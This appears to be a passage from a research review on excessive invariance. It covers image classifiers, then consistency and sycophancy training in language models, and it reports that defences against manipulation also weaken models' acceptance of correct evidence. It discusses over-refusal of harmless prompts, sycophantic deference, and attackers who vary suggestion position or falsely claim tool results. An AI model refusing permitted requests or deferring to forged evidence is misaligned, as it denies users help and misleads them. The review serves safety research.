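If a smoother copy in the full experiment resisted jailbreaks that use conversation and role play as well as optimized strings, and refused no more harmless prompts than the other copies, the optimists would be right that robustness to small changes carries over. If it resisted only the optimized strings, its robustness would not have carried over.

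## Whether insensitivity removes responses the model needs

If users can't change a model's answers, they can't manipulate it, but they also can't correct its mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether training can make a model resist manipulation and still accept correction. Some think that giving in to pressure and accepting good reasons depend on the same ability, so weakening one weakens the other. Others have trained models that improved at both resisting pressure and accepting good reasons, and they blame one-sided training data when a model improves at one but gets worse at the other.

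The problem of excessive invariance, in which a model fails to respond to a change that matters, first drew attention in image classifiers.

### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

Even undefended classifiers have this problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can also run in reverse. It turns a photograph's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, and only 1,000 of them, one per class, determine its answer. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as for standard networks, and a similar attack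 worked on a standard network too.

Their explanation is that training rewards a network for using any features that predict the label, but not for using all of them. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated which digit it was. Two networks made almost no errors on these images, but got 57% and 74% of the digits wrong without the extra pixel.

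Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that defenses can make the problem worse. They took an image of a digit, such as an 8, and found the training image of a different digit that matched it most closely after small rotations and shifts. They then copied just enough of the difference onto the 8 to turn it into, say, a 3. The successful altered images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. In other versions of the attack, they could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

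Forty people labeled the altered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images with few changed pixels, 21 of the images with the 0.3 limit, and 37 of the images with the 0.4 limit. The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on the images that people saw as a different digit.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
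|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained against changes of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from at most a few dozen images, but all five defended classifiers did worse than the undefended one on every kind of change. The problem appeared even in classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1, and training against larger changes made it worse.

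A certificate doesn't prevent these errors. One classifier came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even when the alteration turns the digit into a different one.

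Rounding pixels, as feature squeezing does, can also erase differences the model needs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows images of a 1 and a 4 that become identical when every pixel is rounded to black or white.

They also analyzed a classifier that tells apart the two nested spheres of *Adversarial Spheres* by measuring distance from the center with only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It classifies nearly every test point correctly. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. The attacker can also slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the center lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will wrongly place it on the inner sphere. Both errors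 occur because the classifier ignores coordinates that the task needs.

### Why one fixed distance can't work

A fixed limit on image changes causes the same problem as a limit on word changes in text. A limit small enough to exclude every change of class leaves the model vulnerable to larger changes that people would consider harmless, while a larger limit makes it give the old label to an image that now belongs to another class. In an example from Tramèr's team, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple moves the image by about 19 units of straight-line distance, and random noise of the same size is barely visible.

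A distance measure without this problem would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a measure could classify perfectly by giving each image the label of its nearest labeled example, so finding the measure is as hard as solving the task.

The argument applies to defenses that treat every change below a fixed size as irrelevant, and it matters little at the small distances that current certificates for photographs cover. People notice pineapples and ignore noise, so the argument doesn't rule out a classifier that does both.

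Overly invariant classifiers can still score well on standard tests because the test images share the regularities of the training images. In the MNIST digits, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. A classifier that relies on it can look accurate and robust in testing but fail when someone redraws the digit.

### Correct suggestions lose influence too

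For a language model, a correct suggestion is the counterpart of a redrawn digit. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* tested whether models still follow correct suggestions after consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. It compared four methods, three of which match the model's output, activations or attention weights across the two cases. The fourth, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

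Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always with the suggestion before the question. All four methods reduced the effect of wrong suggestions. On questions Gemma could answer correctly by itself, it followed wrong suggestions 49% of the time before training and 9% to 26% afterward, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%.

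The researchers then looked at questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, both before and after training. They suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model followed each kind of suggestion before and after training.

| What training matches | Gemma, correct suggestion | Gemma, wrong suggestion | Llama, correct suggestion | Llama, wrong suggestion |
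|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention weights | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate of suggested answers | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

With all four methods, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers counted a method as selective if the loss was at most half as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones. None came close when the researchers combined results from all the positions in the prompt.

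The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When the suggestion came before the question, as in training, activation matching removed 93% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. It removed 70% when the suggestion came between the question and the answer options, 10% just after the options and 7% at the end of the prompt. After output matching, Llama followed wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt more often than the original model did. The main exception was rate matching on Llama, which still removed 62% at the end of the prompt. An attacker can choose where to put a suggestion, so testing only the trained position can badly overstate the protection.

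Training weakened the suggestion's effect but left the mechanism in place. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a suggestion to the answer. The researchers took the errors that remained after training and replaced those heads' activations with the values they had without the suggestion. This corrected 84% to 91% of the remaining errors on Gemma and 60% to 81% on Llama. In the original models, it had corrected 82% on Gemma and 65% on Llama. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

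### Why training has this effect

A model can satisfy any of these training objectives perfectly by ignoring the suggestion. Output matching also preserves plain answers that are wrong, so it can train the model to reject a correct suggestion. In the experiment, the suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions. Gemma's saved answer disagreed with it in 144 of those cases, and Llama's in 114.

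The researchers tried to fix this by changing the saved answers. In one version, they kept the model's correct answers, replaced a wrong answer if the suggestion was right, and dropped the other questions. On Gemma, this weakened the training without making it selective. Correct suggestions lost 24 percentage points of influence instead of 38, but wrong suggestions also lost less, 23 points instead of 30.

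If a model already defers too much to users, training it to copy its own answers can make it defer more. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani first trained models on math problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Activation matching increased this sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output matching increased it by 10 points, but the result varied too much between runs to be statistically significant.

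Africa and Mani point out that Irpan's team got the opposite result because it started with models whose plain answers were usually not sycophantic. In their own comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in the versions without instruction tuning and had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned ones. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who use consistency training before instruction tuning.

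It's debatable how much is lost when a model ignores correct suggestions. "I believe the answer is C" gives no reason, so an operator who hasn't approved users' guesses as grounds for an answer may be happy with a model that ignores them all. But a guess can be weak evidence: if a model is evenly split between two answers and its users are right four times out of five, it should follow their suggestion. A fairer test would compare how the model responds to good reasons and to mere insistence.

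### Evidence and insistence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, made this comparison on four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, they replied that they thought a specific wrong answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right answer, presented either plainly or as the user's opinion. The table shows averages across the four sets before any extra training.

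| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a plain note | Corrected a wrong answer after the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen gave in to pressure about a quarter as often as the Llama models but corrected itself after a plain note almost as often as they did, so a model can be less sensitive to pressure without being much less responsive to correction.

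Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four models to prefer replies that kept a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained Llama 3.1 gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often after a plain note. Across the four models and four datasets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of those 12 the model got worse at using evidence.

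Training on both kinds of example worked better. In 9 of the 16 cases, the models gave in less often and made better use of both kinds of note. Llama 3.1 gave in 47 points less often on questions about obscure people and things, and corrected itself 14 to 20 points more often. But in the other seven cases, at least one measure got worse. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both responses, which may explain why the responses are hard to separate.

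Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to users is mostly a side effect of a useful habit, revising answers in light of new information. They gave four recent models false answers from various sources. The models followed an apparently reliable source much more often than the user, and the higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often they followed it. The models deferred to the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, so they don't seem to be simply seeking the user's approval.

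The less deferential models were also harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Within individual models, instructions and other quick fixes that reduced deference to users also reduced acceptance of reliable sources, with a correlation of about 0.9, so greater confidence in its answers may not fully explain Opus's results.

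Shapira and colleagues pruned a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models' other abilities stayed largely intact, but they became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. So a pruned model can do well on general tests and still lack a response its users need.

### Training a model to resist and accept

The best evidence that a model can learn both to resist persuasion and to accept it comes from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. Some replies argued from logic, emotion or authority, and others resisted or gave in. Each reply earned a point for a correct answer and another for every correct answer later in its branch of the conversation. The researchers then trained models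 to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies.

One version was trained only on examples of resisting bad arguments, another only on examples of accepting good ones, and a third on equal numbers of both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns give its accuracy on trivia before and after a user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
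|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The resist-only model was the hardest to misinform, but on average it was much less accurate even before anyone challenged it, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. The balanced model was nearly as hard to misinform and lost no accuracy. On another test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

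The balanced models switched answers mainly when they rated their own answer as unlikely and the alternative as likely. That works well for trivia that a model has partly learned. It would probably help less with a true but surprising correction, such as a change in the law after the model's training ended, because the new answer would look implausible. To judge that correction, the model would have to weigh the evidence for it.

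Both this experiment and Ma's joint training support the view that one-sided data causes much of the loss. But shared neurons and heads remain a plausible reason why balanced data didn't always help.

### Refusing harmless requests

In a model trained to resist jailbreaks, excessive invariance shows up as over-refusal. The model sometimes keeps refusing even when a harmful request is changed into a harmless one.

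Several of the defenses against jailbreaks also made some models refuse more harmless prompts. Irpan's output matching, Si's pruning of the weights behind unsafe replies, and latent adversarial training against a fixed harmful reply each raised at least one model's refusal rate on such prompts by 23 to 28 percentage points.

These rates come from prompts that researchers chose because they look dangerous, so they overstate how often a model would refuse an ordinary user. If one everyday prompt in 100 is like these, a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 20% adds about one wrongful refusal per 1,000 prompts. But a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer asking about security flaws would see far more of these refusals than someone asking for recipes.

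The cause may be much the same as with suggestions, since Irpan's jailbreak training included no disguised requests that the model should answer. Adding harmless examples may not be enough, because target-free latent training included them and still increased wrongful refusals.

### Deciding what may change an answer

To remove unneeded sensitivity, an operator has to specify which features of the input may change the model's answer. This is hard to do in general terms because whether words are evidence or pressure can depend on the setting. "Are you sure?" adds no information after a model has named a capital city, but after a long calculation it may prompt the model to find a real mistake. "My doctor told me to take two" is useful information for an app that schedules reminders, but it's an unverified claim for a system that decides whether to release a prescription drug.

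Attackers can also forge the kinds of evidence a model is allowed to respond to. Shapira's team found that models were particularly likely to accept a false answer from a lookup tool. Most were almost as likely to accept it when the user only said the tool had returned it. Anyone can make that claim, or claim that a source has been right 95% of the time. An operator who wants the model to trust a tool therefore needs to approve the channel the result arrives through and make sure users can't write to it.

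One reply is that most deployed systems have narrow tasks, so the list of approved features can be short. A company that checks invoices for forgery can use ordinary software to extract the amount, date, supplier and account number, and give the model only those fields. A persuasive note in the margin would then never reach the model. This is much like switching off an unused Windows service. A general assistant can't work this way, because almost any text might matter to some request.

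Even a narrow task can be hard to specify, as the handwritten digits show. Tramèr's team knew that small rotations and shifts don't change a digit, so they trained classifiers to ignore those as well as small changes to each pixel. These classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained to ignore larger pixel changes still did worse than an undefended classifier. The range of pixel changes they were trained to ignore still included some that mattered.

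### Tests with good and bad reasons

Each experiment so far leaves out part of the comparison. The study of the four consistency methods used suggestions without reasons. Ma's reference notes always supported the right answer and the pressure always favored a wrong one, so a model could score well by following anything labeled a reference note.

A better test would pair valid and invalid reasons that have the same length, tone and structure. Suppose a model has said that 17 × 6 is 112, and a user replies, "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so it's 102." In the paired case, the model has correctly said 102, and the user replies, "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 52, so it's 112." A model that responds to reasons will change its answer only in the first case. A model that gives in to any objection will change it in both, and a model that ignores objections will change it in neither.

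Each reason should appear at several points in the prompt and in several wordings, including some that training didn't use. It should also appear both as a real tool result and as a user's claim about a tool result. The cue study's test set combined 400 questions, six wordings, four positions and two suggestions (one correct and one wrong), for a total of 19,200 prompts. Adding versions with reasons would double that, which is still feasible for models of this size.

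A good test would check whether the model favors one letter and score complete replies. After rate matching, Gemma answered D to more than half of the questions that contained no suggestion, which made it look resistant to suggestions of A, B or C. The answer judged from the model's first token also differed from the answer in its full reply on up to a fifth of prompts.

Refusals also need paired examples. Two versions of the same role-play could differ only in whether the user asks for help picking a neighbor's lock or their own, and the model should refuse only when the lock is the neighbor's.

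If training on such pairs made a model much less responsive to bad reasons but preserved most of its response to good ones, and this held for positions and wordings not used in training, then a model could resist manipulation without ignoring good reasons. If models still lost both responses together after balanced training, it would be much more plausible that the two responses depend on one ability.
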